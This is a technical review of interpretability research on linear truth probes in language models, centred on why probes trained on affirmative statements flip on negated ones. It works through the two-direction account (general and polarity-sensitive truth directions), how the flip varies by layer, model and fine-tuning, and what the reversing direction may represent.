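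Laurito and colleagues argue that a word like "Banana", which appears in both members of a contrast pair, can still affect the difference between them if the model also represents combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "Banana" and "positive" is present. Changing the label changes that combination in opposite ways for "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. Normalising the two groups of prompts separately removes this difference between the groups.

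On Mistral-7B, the method raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression with labels. With Alice's opinion, it raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.77. The method made almost no difference when the only change was in the prompt's request for the truth, such as attributing the answers to a careful professor.

All these pairs had labels added at the end, and there is reason to expect problems with pairs that differ by an inserted "not". Both members of such a pair have the same un-negated counterpart, so the truth of that counterpart remains after averaging and could determine the clusters. In a cluster where every counterpart is true, all the affirmative statements are true and all the negated ones are false. Subtracting the mean of each class within that cluster would then remove the truth signal along with polarity. Laurito and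 colleagues list as a limitation that their method requires pair averages with no information about the knowledge they want to find. Probes that flip on negated statements suggest that the averages for those statements do contain this information.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) take a different approach in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. Their method, polarity-aware CCS, diagnoses problems with a probe and doesn't aim to make the probe more accurate. They pair a harmful statement, such as "Indigenous cultures are not advanced", with a safe one that contradicts it. They then add "Yes" and "No" to each statement and train an ordinary CCS probe on all four inputs.

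Besides accuracy at separating safe from harmful statements, they compute two measures. Polar consistency compares the probe's output for accepting one statement with its output for rejecting the opposite one. It is 0 for a perfectly symmetric probe and negative if the "Yes" and "No" inputs favour different statements. The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

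p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

A confident probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same output and score close to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would score 0.5, and an ideal probe would score 0.

In one of their datasets, every pair uses negation, but "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that only detected "not" would get about 53% accuracy. This design would have helped Levinstein and Herrmann. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers reached at least 75% accuracy on this dataset and a second one that also included rephrased pairs, compared with only 1.6% of layers in smaller models.

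Those probes used more than polarity, but they were far from ideal. Among the larger models' layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not much better than the 0.5 of a probe that always outputs 0.5. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the index in larger models changed by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 between negated and rephrased pairs, so the probes were evidently sensitive to "not". However, the labels mark statements as safe or harmful rather than true or false.

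None of these studies trained CCS on affirmative statements with "Yes" or "No" added and then tested it on negated ones, which would be the CCS equivalent of the test that supervised probes fail. In the training data, "Yes" would be correct exactly when the city is in the named country. A probe could satisfy both losses by tracking whether the answer fits the city and country, and would then score "Yes" above "No" after "Paris is not in France". This kind of pair leaves CCS with the same ambiguity as a supervised probe, and its losses would not prevent its answers from flipping on negated statements.

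## How would two truth directions explain the failure?

The leading explanation of why truth probes fail on negated statements comes from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which proposes that activations separate true statements from false ones along two directions. Along the first, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, true negated statements lie on the opposite side from true affirmative ones. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, so a probe fitted only to affirmative statements uses both. On negated statements, the second direction then pushes the probe's output toward the wrong answer, offsetting the first.

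Written as a formula, the account is

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here h is the activation over a statement's last token, and μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, such as cities. As before, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The formula places the four kinds of statement at four points:

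| Statement | τ | p | τ × p | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | μ + t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G + t_P |

Individual activations scatter around these points. The product τ × p equals the truth value of the un-negated counterpart, which is the quantity c from the discussion of affirmative data. This does not establish that t_P represents the counterpart's truth, because other features could follow the same pattern of signs.

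### Estimating the directions

Bürger and colleagues collected affirmative and negated statements on each of six topics: animals, cities, chemical elements, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) reused the collection in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* and counted 5,202 statements. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues used activations from layer 12. They chose layers by comparing the distance between the activations for true and false statements with the spread within each group.

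*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) restates the fitting procedure. The procedure first subtracts each topic's average activation, which removes μ, and then uses least squares to find the t_G and t_P that reproduce the remaining activations with the smallest total squared error. Because this fit predicts each activation value from only two labels, τ and τ × p, it has far less room to overfit than an ordinary probe, which predicts a label from thousands of activation values.

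When the four kinds of statement are equally common, the least-squares solution is a pair of averages:

t_G = average of τ·(h − μ)

t_P = average of τ·p·(h − μ)

Multiplying τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P by τ gives t_G + p·t_P, because τ² is always 1. Half the statements have p = +1 and half have p = −1, so the second term averages to zero and leaves t_G. Multiplying by τ·p instead, then averaging, leaves t_P.

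Ichmoukhamedov and Martens point out that a probe fitted to activations with topic averages subtracted can't judge a single new statement on its own. The user must first estimate the right average, or fit a threshold, for that kind of text. This doesn't affect the AUROC within a topic, which depends only on how the probe ranks the statements.

In a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger lists four models that show the two-dimensional pattern: Llama-3-8B (base and instruct), Llama-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. These cover a narrow range of sizes for a finding the paper calls universal, but the later *Social Priors* extends the range to the much larger Qwen3-32B. Its probe that scored 1.0 on both polarities is a t_G fitted with the same model of activations at layer 49.

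### Transfer, collapse and flip

The formula also gives the direction that a probe finds if it sees only one polarity. Among affirmative statements, the true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P. Half the difference between these averages is the affirmative truth direction, t_A. The same calculation for negated statements gives the negated truth direction, t_N:

t_A = t_G + t_P

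t_N = t_G − t_P

How well a difference-of-means probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements depends on the product of these two vectors. When they are multiplied out, the cross terms cancel:

t_A·t_N = (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, then t_A and t_N both have squared length |t_G|² + |t_P|², and the cosine of the angle between them is

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

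So the outcome depends on which direction is longer. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, k). With the topic average removed, the affirmative probe gives these average scores:

| Length of t_P (k) | Cosine | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | transfers |
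| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | collapses |
| 2 | −0.6 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 | flips |

The probe scores well on affirmative statements in every row, and best in the last row because the longer t_P pushes true and false statements further apart. A high score on affirmative statements is therefore not evidence that a probe will transfer to negated ones.

The cosine formula assumes that t_G and t_P are at right angles, but the sorting into transfer, collapse and flip works at any angle because the sign of t_A·t_N depends only on the lengths of t_G and t_P. The right-angle condition is also easy to check. Since |t_A|² − |t_N|² = 4·t_G·t_P, it holds exactly when true and false statements are as far apart among negated statements as among affirmative ones.

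The rule is only approximate for logistic regression, which gives less weight to directions along which activations scatter widely. Its result depends roughly on each vector's length relative to the scatter along it. If activations scattered much more along t_P than along t_G, a logistic probe could transfer where a difference-of-means probe flipped.

The account fits the angles that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-13B. The truth directions for cities and neg_cities were roughly at right angles, so t_G and t_P were about equally long. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. If p marks which of those two phrases a statement contains, t_P must have been much longer than t_G for number comparisons.

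### All four forms of each fact

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Each fact appeared in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. Vicidomini calculated t_A and t_N from the average activations of the four groups, then obtained t_G from their sum and t_P from their difference. Vicidomini chose the layer using only affirmative statements and ran the tests on facts not used in the fitting.

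| Measurement at layer 14 | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC of the affirmative axis on affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| AUROC of the affirmative axis on negated statements | 0.079 |
| AUROC of t_G on negated statements | 0.954 |
| Cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N | −0.415 |

The cosine is clearly negative, which means that t_P was longer than t_G. If r stands for |t_P|² / |t_G|², the cosine formula becomes (1 − r) / (1 + r) = −0.415, so r ≈ 2.4 and the direction that reverses was about 1.6 times as long as the general one. This estimate assumes that t_G and t_P were at right angles, but it isn't very sensitive to that. If t_N had been one and a half times as long as t_A, for example, r would still have been about 2.2.

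The flip was stronger than expected from the cosine alone. If the scores in all four groups were normally distributed with the same spread, and t_A and t_N were equally long, an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and a cosine of −0.415 would imply an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated ones. Vicidomini measured 0.079. Perhaps the negated statements scattered less, or true and false ones lay further apart. The formula describes only averages, so it can predict the sign of a failure much better than its size.

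Although t_G was the shorter direction, it ranked negated statements well. To be useful, a truth direction only has to be long compared with the scatter of the activations along it.

A single direction that works on both affirmative and negated statements, like the one in *Social Priors*, is also evidence that the model itself has combined the fact with the "not". A probe fitted only to negated statements can succeed without this combination, by reversing the truth value of the affirmative counterpart. But if activations held only polarity (p) and the counterpart's truth value (c), as two separate signals that add together, no single linear probe could rank both kinds of statement correctly. Its score would have the form a·p + b·c, and b would have to be positive for affirmative statements and negative for negated ones.

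### Finding t_P without labels

Vicidomini then asked which direction would stand out if the analysis had no polarity labels. Each pair of statements, one true and one false, differed in one content word. Some pairs were affirmative and others negated. Vicidomini subtracted one activation from the other in every pair and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences. SVD finds the direction along which a set of vectors is largest overall.

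At layer 15, the leading truth-related direction in the mixed data was nearly parallel to t_P, the direction that reverses under negation. Its cosine similarity was 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

The formula predicts this. Subtracting the false statement from the true one leaves 2(t_G + t_P) in an affirmative pair and 2(t_G − t_P) in a negated pair. SVD looks for the arrow v, of length 1, that makes the sum of the squared products with these differences as large as possible. For n pairs of each polarity, and ignoring scatter, the sum is

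4n·[(v·t_G + v·t_P)² + (v·t_G − v·t_P)²] = 8n·[(v·t_G)² + (v·t_P)²]

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this quantity is largest when v points along the longer of the two. One layer earlier, |t_P|² was about 2.4 times |t_G|², so SVD should have found t_P, and it did. In a model where t_G was longer, the same analysis should find t_G instead. The truth labels within the pairs don't matter, because swapping "true" and "false" only reverses the sign of a difference, and squaring removes the sign.

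The formula also implies that data of a single polarity contain only one truth direction, because every difference is then 2(t_G + t_P). Vicidomini's results on 45 affirmative pairs of common facts agree with this. At layer 16, the leading direction alone had an AUROC of 0.938, and adding the second direction gave 0.931. The second truth direction can be detected only when the data contain both polarities, which may be why researchers working with affirmative statements could take t_A to be the truth direction.

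### t_P is not the polarity direction

A "not" can also shift activations in a way that has nothing to do with truth. To allow for this, one can add a term p·d to the formula, where d is the polarity direction, which separates affirmative statements from negated ones. It is easy to confuse with t_P, but the two order the four statements differently:

| Statement | Side along t_G | Side along t_P | Side along the polarity direction |
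|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia. | − | − | + |
| Paris is not in Australia. | + | − | − |
| Paris is not in France. | − | + | − |

The polarity direction can't rank negated statements by truth, so its expected AUROC on them is 0.5. Along t_P, false negated statements score higher than true ones, which reverses the ranking. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements can't learn the polarity direction, because its training data doesn't vary in polarity, but it does learn t_P.

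Several papers blur the distinction between t_P and the polarity direction. Vicidomini calls t_P "the polarity direction" and says the SVD recovers it. But the two statements in each of those pairs have the same polarity, so p·d cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other, and the analysis could not have found the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues correctly describe t_P as a direction that classifies negated statements the wrong way round, but they also call it the polarity direction and conclude that some probes mainly capture polarity. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the two-dimensional plane as having a truth axis and a polarity axis.

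The name of Bürger and colleagues' classifier, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), may have contributed to the confusion. In the version that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad restate, least squares finds the truth direction, and then a separate logistic regression finds the polarity direction from polarity labels. The polarity direction in the name is therefore d, not t_P.

Keeping them apart also clarifies the results for contrast-consistent search. When a pair consists of a statement and its negation, both members have the same counterpart, so t_P cancels in their difference. With τ as the truth value of the affirmative member, what remains is

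2·d + 2·τ·t_G

Contrast-consistent search on such pairs can therefore confuse truth with d but not with t_P. Supervised probes fitted to affirmative statements can pick up t_P but not d, so the word "not" can cause a different error in each method.

### How much the account explains

For a single topic, the formula can always reproduce the averages of the four groups of statements exactly, because it has four vectors to choose (μ, d, t_G and t_P) once the polarity term is included. Saying that a difference-of-means probe flipped "because t_P is longer than t_G" is close to a restatement, since t_P is longer than t_G exactly when t_A and t_N point more than 90 degrees apart.

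Two claims in this account could have turned out false. The first is that t_G is large enough, relative to the scatter, to rank both affirmative and negated statements. If t_N were exactly opposite to t_A, t_G would be zero and there would be no general truth direction. The evidence from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-32B supports this claim well.

The other claim is that the same t_G and t_P work for every topic, with only μ changing. Bürger and colleagues report that the general direction holds for a wide variety of statements. Vicidomini's results suggest that a shared direction may be only an approximation, at least in a small model. Vicidomini compared a single axis with a logistic probe that could use the whole activation, using affirmative sentences for both. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives, the axis had an AUROC of 0.792 and the probe 0.854. On a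 mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the axis fell to 0.638 while the probe scored 0.841.

A single t_A captured much less of the available information on the mixture than on CounterFact alone. Vicidomini takes the wider gap as a sign that the truth direction changes with the material, but the two datasets also differ in format, which could account for some of the gap.

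It is also unclear whether t_G is a basic feature that the model uses or a combination of other features that happens to follow truth in these statements. A reader of Bürger's summary suggested that some of those features might reverse in new settings, such as French text, just as t_P reverses under negation. Bürger replied that the paper could not rule this out, though t_G had still worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies. He agreed that it needed testing on many more kinds of text.

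The formula describes where activations end up but not how the model produces them. Finding that out requires intervening on the model's computation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports such interventions for a related task, judging whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. It finds partly separate signals for whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether their polarities agree.

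The formula also doesn't determine the lengths of t_G and t_P. Researchers have to measure both in each model, and their relative length seems to vary. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated statements on more topics in more capable models, as expected if t_G is longer relative to t_P in those models.

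## Does the failure depend on the layer and the model?

The relative lengths of t_G and t_P determine whether a probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones, collapses or flips. Both lengths vary across layers and models, so a probe can fail completely on negated statements at one layer and work well at a later layer of the same model.

### From layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues traced this change through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they fitted a logistic probe to affirmative statements from cities and tested it on neg_cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probe ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, and at layer 25 the affirmative probe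 transferred well.

They also measured what share of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along t_P and t_G. If the two directions are at right angles, the shares are proportional to the squared lengths, so they can go straight into the cosine formula for t_A and t_N:

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Cosine of t_A and t_N | Expected result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
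| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | −0.58 | flip |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 | collapse |
| 16 | smaller than t_G's | larger than t_P's | positive | transfer |

At layer 7, t_P was about twice as long as t_G. A cosine of −0.58 can produce an AUROC near 0 because the AUROC also depends on how far apart the true and false statements lie. Suppose the average scores of true and false affirmative statements are six standard deviations apart, t_A and t_N are equally long, and the scatter is the same for both polarities. The average scores of true and false negated statements are then about 3.5 standard deviations apart, with the false ones scoring higher, which gives an AUROC of about 0.007.

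The two shares add up to only 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12. Much of the truth-related variance therefore lies along neither direction, and the cosines are rough estimates.

Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They are right about the balance between the two directions, since the balance at layer 12 is typical of neither earlier nor later layers. But the account itself may also apply at other layers. Its formula allows t_G and t_P to have any lengths, so it is compatible with both a long t_P at layer 7 and a short one at later layers.

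The same sequence appears in LLaMA-2-13B, a base model. Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations for cities and neg_cities at different layers. In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets. The directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. This evidence comes from plots, not measured angles, but it suggests that the transition doesn't require instruction tuning.

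Research on how models process "not" points to similar layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how the base version of Llama-3.1-8B completes prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, the activation over the negated phrase indicated almost perfectly whether a "not" came before it. Around layer 14, attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, carried a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy. Around layer 17, some attention favoured the answer to the un-negated prompt, and disabling it improved accuracy. This timing fits the flip, because from layer 4 to layer 10 the activations already encode the "not" but the model may not yet have combined it with the fact. However, the study tested how the model predicts a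 word, which is a different task from judging whether a statement is true.

Poulis and colleagues tested three more models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it. In all three, probes at 60% to 90% of the network's depth transferred well among simple factual tasks, including from affirmative to negated statements. But they reported the variance shares only for the 8B Llama model, so it is uncertain whether t_G overtakes t_P in the same way in other models.

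The best layer also depends on the statements being tested. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on more complex ones, such as statements joined by "and" or "or". Accuracy peaked at layer 16 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, two layers later than on simple statements. In Gemma-2-9B, Bürger and colleagues' method levelled off at layer 21. Both layers are halfway through their networks.

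Testing on affirmative statements doesn't show which layers are safe from the flip on negated ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on affirmative statements were already near perfect at layer 4, where the flip was almost total. The flip Vicidomini found in Qwen2.5-1.5B also occurred at a layer chosen for its scores on affirmative statements.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the experiments above, Poulis and colleagues gave the model a bare statement and read the activation at its full stop. They also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and fitted new probes to the activations at the final colon.

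The new directions were very different from those found with bare statements, and for cities and neg_cities the two were almost at right angles. When Poulis and colleagues applied the old probes to the new activations, performance dropped sharply at some layers, even though the statements had the same polarity as in training. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so the wording seems to matter much less than whether the prompt includes a request for a judgment.

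The instruction isn't the only thing that changed, since the probe also read a later token. Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to separate the two:

| Change to the prompt | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| Replace the final colon with a full stop | Close to the direction with the colon |
| Keep the question but remove "Answer:" | Close to the direction for bare statements |
| Replace the question with "Read the following sentence." or random words, but keep "Answer:" | Mostly far from the direction for bare statements, but closer than with a request to judge |

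The shift depends on both the instruction and the position of the token the probe reads, while the punctuation mark itself evidently matters little. The question had little effect when the probe read the statement's own full stop, and adding "Answer:" changed the direction even without a request to judge. Poulis and colleagues emphasise the instruction, partly because transfer between tasks was about the same for prompts without a request to judge as for bare statements.

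Instructions to judge correctness improved some kinds of transfer. At layer 25, a probe fitted to bare equations like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 across affirmative, negated and conjoined statements about cities. With the instructions, the average rose to 1.0. For equations with two operations, transfer was weak without instructions and averaged 0.96 with them.

Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was strong both with and without instructions, so instructions had little room to improve it. The comparison covers only layers at least 60% of the way through the network, well after the flip, so it doesn't show whether asking for a judgment would prevent the flip at layer 7.

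### From model to model

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* holds the procedure fixed and varies the model. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four types of probe gave nearly the same results, which supports the researchers' view that the model matters more than the probe. The table shows on how many of the six topics the affirmative probes passed when tested on negated statements:

| Model | Layer | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
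|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 of 6 |

Parameter count alone can't explain the differences between models. Mistral-7B is about the same size as Llama-2-7B but passed on four more topics, and Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B. The researchers attribute the pattern to general capability, which depends on training as well as size. They expect t_A and t_G to move closer together as models become more capable.

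These counts come from a single layer of each model, about a third to two-fifths of the way through. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is almost exactly where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P balanced. A small difference in their lengths there could determine whether a topic passes or fails, and the same model might pass on more topics a few layers later. The split between topics suggests that t_G doesn't overtake t_P at the same layer for every topic. Poulis and colleagues tested negation only on statements about cities.

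A badly chosen layer is a less likely explanation for Llama-2-7B. The researchers chose layers using the ratio of the variance between true and false statements to the variance within each group, calculated on both affirmative and negated statements. In such data, t_P largely cancels out of the difference between the true and false averages, so a high ratio requires a long t_G. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio peaked clearly only for Spanish translations. For the other five topics, true and false statements were hardly separated at any layer, which suggests that t_G was weak throughout the network.

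Marks and Tegmark's results for the LLaMA-2 family fit this. In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B model they separated along the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features, and that perhaps later layers within a single model do too.

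### Flips in later layers

Reading a later layer doesn't avoid the flip in every model, so t_G must not always overtake t_P by the middle of the network. In LLaMA 30b, probes did worse than guessing on negated facts even in the last layers. Laubrock found flips two-thirds of the way through the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

Laubrock calculates d′, the gap between true and false statements in standard deviations, from the AUROC:

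d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With 748 pairs of statements, Laubrock's method caps d′ at 4.54, which means the ranking is perfect or nearly perfect.

For OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock also tested the same models after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The values below are d′ on negated statements:

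| Measurement | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to affirmative statements | −1.28 | +0.69 | −1.43 | +3.05 |
| Probe fitted to negated statements | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| The model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Fine-tuning raised the affirmative probe's AUROC from below chance to above chance in both models. It rose to about 0.98 in Apertus but only 0.69 in OLMo 2, although the fine-tuned OLMo 2's own answers had an AUROC of about 0.99. A model can therefore handle negation well in its answers while an affirmative probe still does poorly.

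The probes fitted to negated statements were perfect before and after fine-tuning, so the information was already present, and fine-tuning changed how it related to the affirmative truth direction. In the two-direction account, t_G became more influential relative to t_P, though Laubrock measured neither.

To find which layers accounted for the improvement from fine-tuning, Laubrock built hybrid models that combined the lower layers of one version, base or fine-tuned, with the upper layers of the other. In OLMo 2, a hybrid with 8 base layers below fine-tuned ones answered as well as the fully fine-tuned model. With 16 base layers, the improvement was gone. In Apertus, 12 base layers removed most of the improvement and 16 removed all of it. The changes that improved the answers were therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16 of 32, the same range in which t_G overtakes t_P in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

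Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations over the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never produced more than 23%, while copying those over the tokens after the statement produced 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, but in Apertus it mainly changed how the model processes the tokens that follow. A probe that reads the activations at the statement's full stop might therefore miss much of the change in Apertus.

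The fine-tuning data may explain the improvement. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in OLMo 2's data and estimated about 2,300 in Apertus's. But Laubrock notes that this search alone can't show that those examples caused the improvement.

### Depth, scale, tuning or token?

The results come from very different set-ups:

| Model | Instruction-tuned or fine-tuned? | Layer | Token | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
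|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 4–10 of 32 | full stop | flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 25 of 32 | full stop | transfers |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 14 of 28 | full stop | flips |
| LLaMA 30b | no | 52–60 of 60 | last word | mixed, mostly worse than guessing |
| OLMo 2 and Apertus | no | two-thirds of the way | end of "Answer:" | flips |
| OLMo 2 and Apertus | yes | two-thirds of the way | end of "Answer:" | transfers, weakly in OLMo 2 |

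Depth has the clearest effect within a single model. Poulis and colleagues kept the statements, token and type of probe the same, and changing the layer alone turned an almost total flip into good transfer. But depth can't explain why probes on other models flip at layers as late as those where probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transfer well.

Tuning could explain much of this difference. All four models in the layer study were instruction-tuned, while all the late flips were in base models. Laubrock's comparison is the best evidence, because fine-tuning was the only difference between the two versions of each model. However, the directions for affirmative and negated statements also lined up in the later layers of the base LLaMA-2-13B, so tuning doesn't seem to be necessary. Tuning also made little difference in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, where the base and tuned versions of a model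 passed on the same number of topics, except at 70B, where the tuned version passed on six and the base version on five. That comparison may have missed an effect, since it used early-middle layers and counted only passes.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Probes do better on larger models within the LLaMA-2 family, but they did badly on the last layers of LLaMA 30b, which is more than twice the size of LLaMA-2-13B. This comparison isn't a fair test of size, because LLaMA 30b is from an earlier generation and Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on more varied statements. The layer study covered only models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, a range too narrow to settle the question.

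The choice of token is the weakest explanation for the flips, because they occur both at the full stop and after "Answer:", and partially at the last word. Vicidomini found that without the full stop, a probe could get an average AUROC of 0.534 from the word embeddings alone, before the model had processed the sentence. This is a reason to prefer the full stop to the last word, but the advantage is far too small to account for the late failures.

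Still, different tokens can carry different parts of the computation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* tested this by replacing part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. On the hardest test, swapping the part that represented polarity at the last token of a claim changed the answer as predicted in 88.1% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini. The success rate was much lower at the token where the model gives its answer. The activation that a probe reads at the end of a statement may therefore contain a separate polarity signal that is weaker by the time the model answers.

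The best-fitting explanation is that t_G tends to grow relative to t_P as a negated statement passes through the layers, and that training affects how early t_G becomes stronger than t_P, or whether it does at all. On this view, t_G was not yet stronger two-thirds of the way through the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but it was in their fine-tuned versions. Measuring t_G and t_P at every layer of a base model and its fine-tuned version, at both the full stop and the answer token, would test this directly.

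## What does the direction that flips represent?

The two-direction account describes where statements fall along t_P, the direction that reverses under negation, but not which property of a statement puts it there. That property may be c, the truth value of the statement's un-negated counterpart, because a statement's side along t_P depends on τ × p, which equals c.

Multiplying c = τ × p by p gives τ = c × p, because p² is always 1. Each of the three quantities is the product of the other two, so we can't tell from the labels which ones a model computes first. It might match the city to the country and then apply the "not", in which case c would be an intermediate step in working out the truth. Or it might work out the truth first and then combine it with polarity, which would make c a by-product.

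Nor does t_P have to represent c exactly. When the four kinds of statement are equally common, t_P is the average of c·(h − μ). Suppose that activations contain a feature f along a direction v, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its contribution to t_P is then

average of c·f·v = (correlation of f with c) × v

Every feature that correlates with c therefore contributes to t_P, and several of the explanations below could be partly right at once.

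### Matching first, "not" later

The simplest explanation is that the model represents whether the subject and the attribute belong together before it accounts for the "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "close association". They suggest that later layers compute a more abstract feature and make it more prominent, and that this feature correlates with truth in both the cities and neg_cities datasets.

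This predicts both a flip and the order in which the directions appear. The model has to compute the match before it can compute the truth of a negated statement, so t_P should be prominent in earlier layers than t_G. That is the order in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, judging by plots, in LLaMA-2-13B.

Literal association can't fully explain the direction that flips, though. Eighty-one and fifty-four are equally associated in either order, yet the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite in LLaMA-2-13B. The feature that reverses there is more likely to be which number is bigger. The models seem to have the information needed for that comparison. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers linearly, though on an uneven scale, with a much wider gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty.

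A broader version of the idea, which covers both cases, is that the model first compares the two things a statement mentions and only later applies the word that decides whether the result makes the statement true.

### Likely text

Another candidate is how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured how the log probability that the model assigns to a statement correlates with its truth. The last column below converts each correlation into the AUROC that log probability would have as a truth score, assuming that half the statements are true and that scores are normally distributed with equal spread:

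| Dataset | Correlation with truth | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

A truth probe based only on text probability would be almost perfect on affirmative statements and would flip strongly on negated ones. Vicidomini measured a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with AUROCs of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, though the statements were different and the model was much smaller. A feature that followed log probability would also contribute almost entirely to t_P. If the feature is scaled separately within each polarity, its correlation across cities and neg_cities is (0.85 + 0.63)/2 = 0.74 with c, but only (0.85 − 0.63)/2 = 0.11 with τ.

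Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" to test whether their truth probes were just detecting probable text. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages state no particular facts, so a probe that separates the two groups has to use something like probability.

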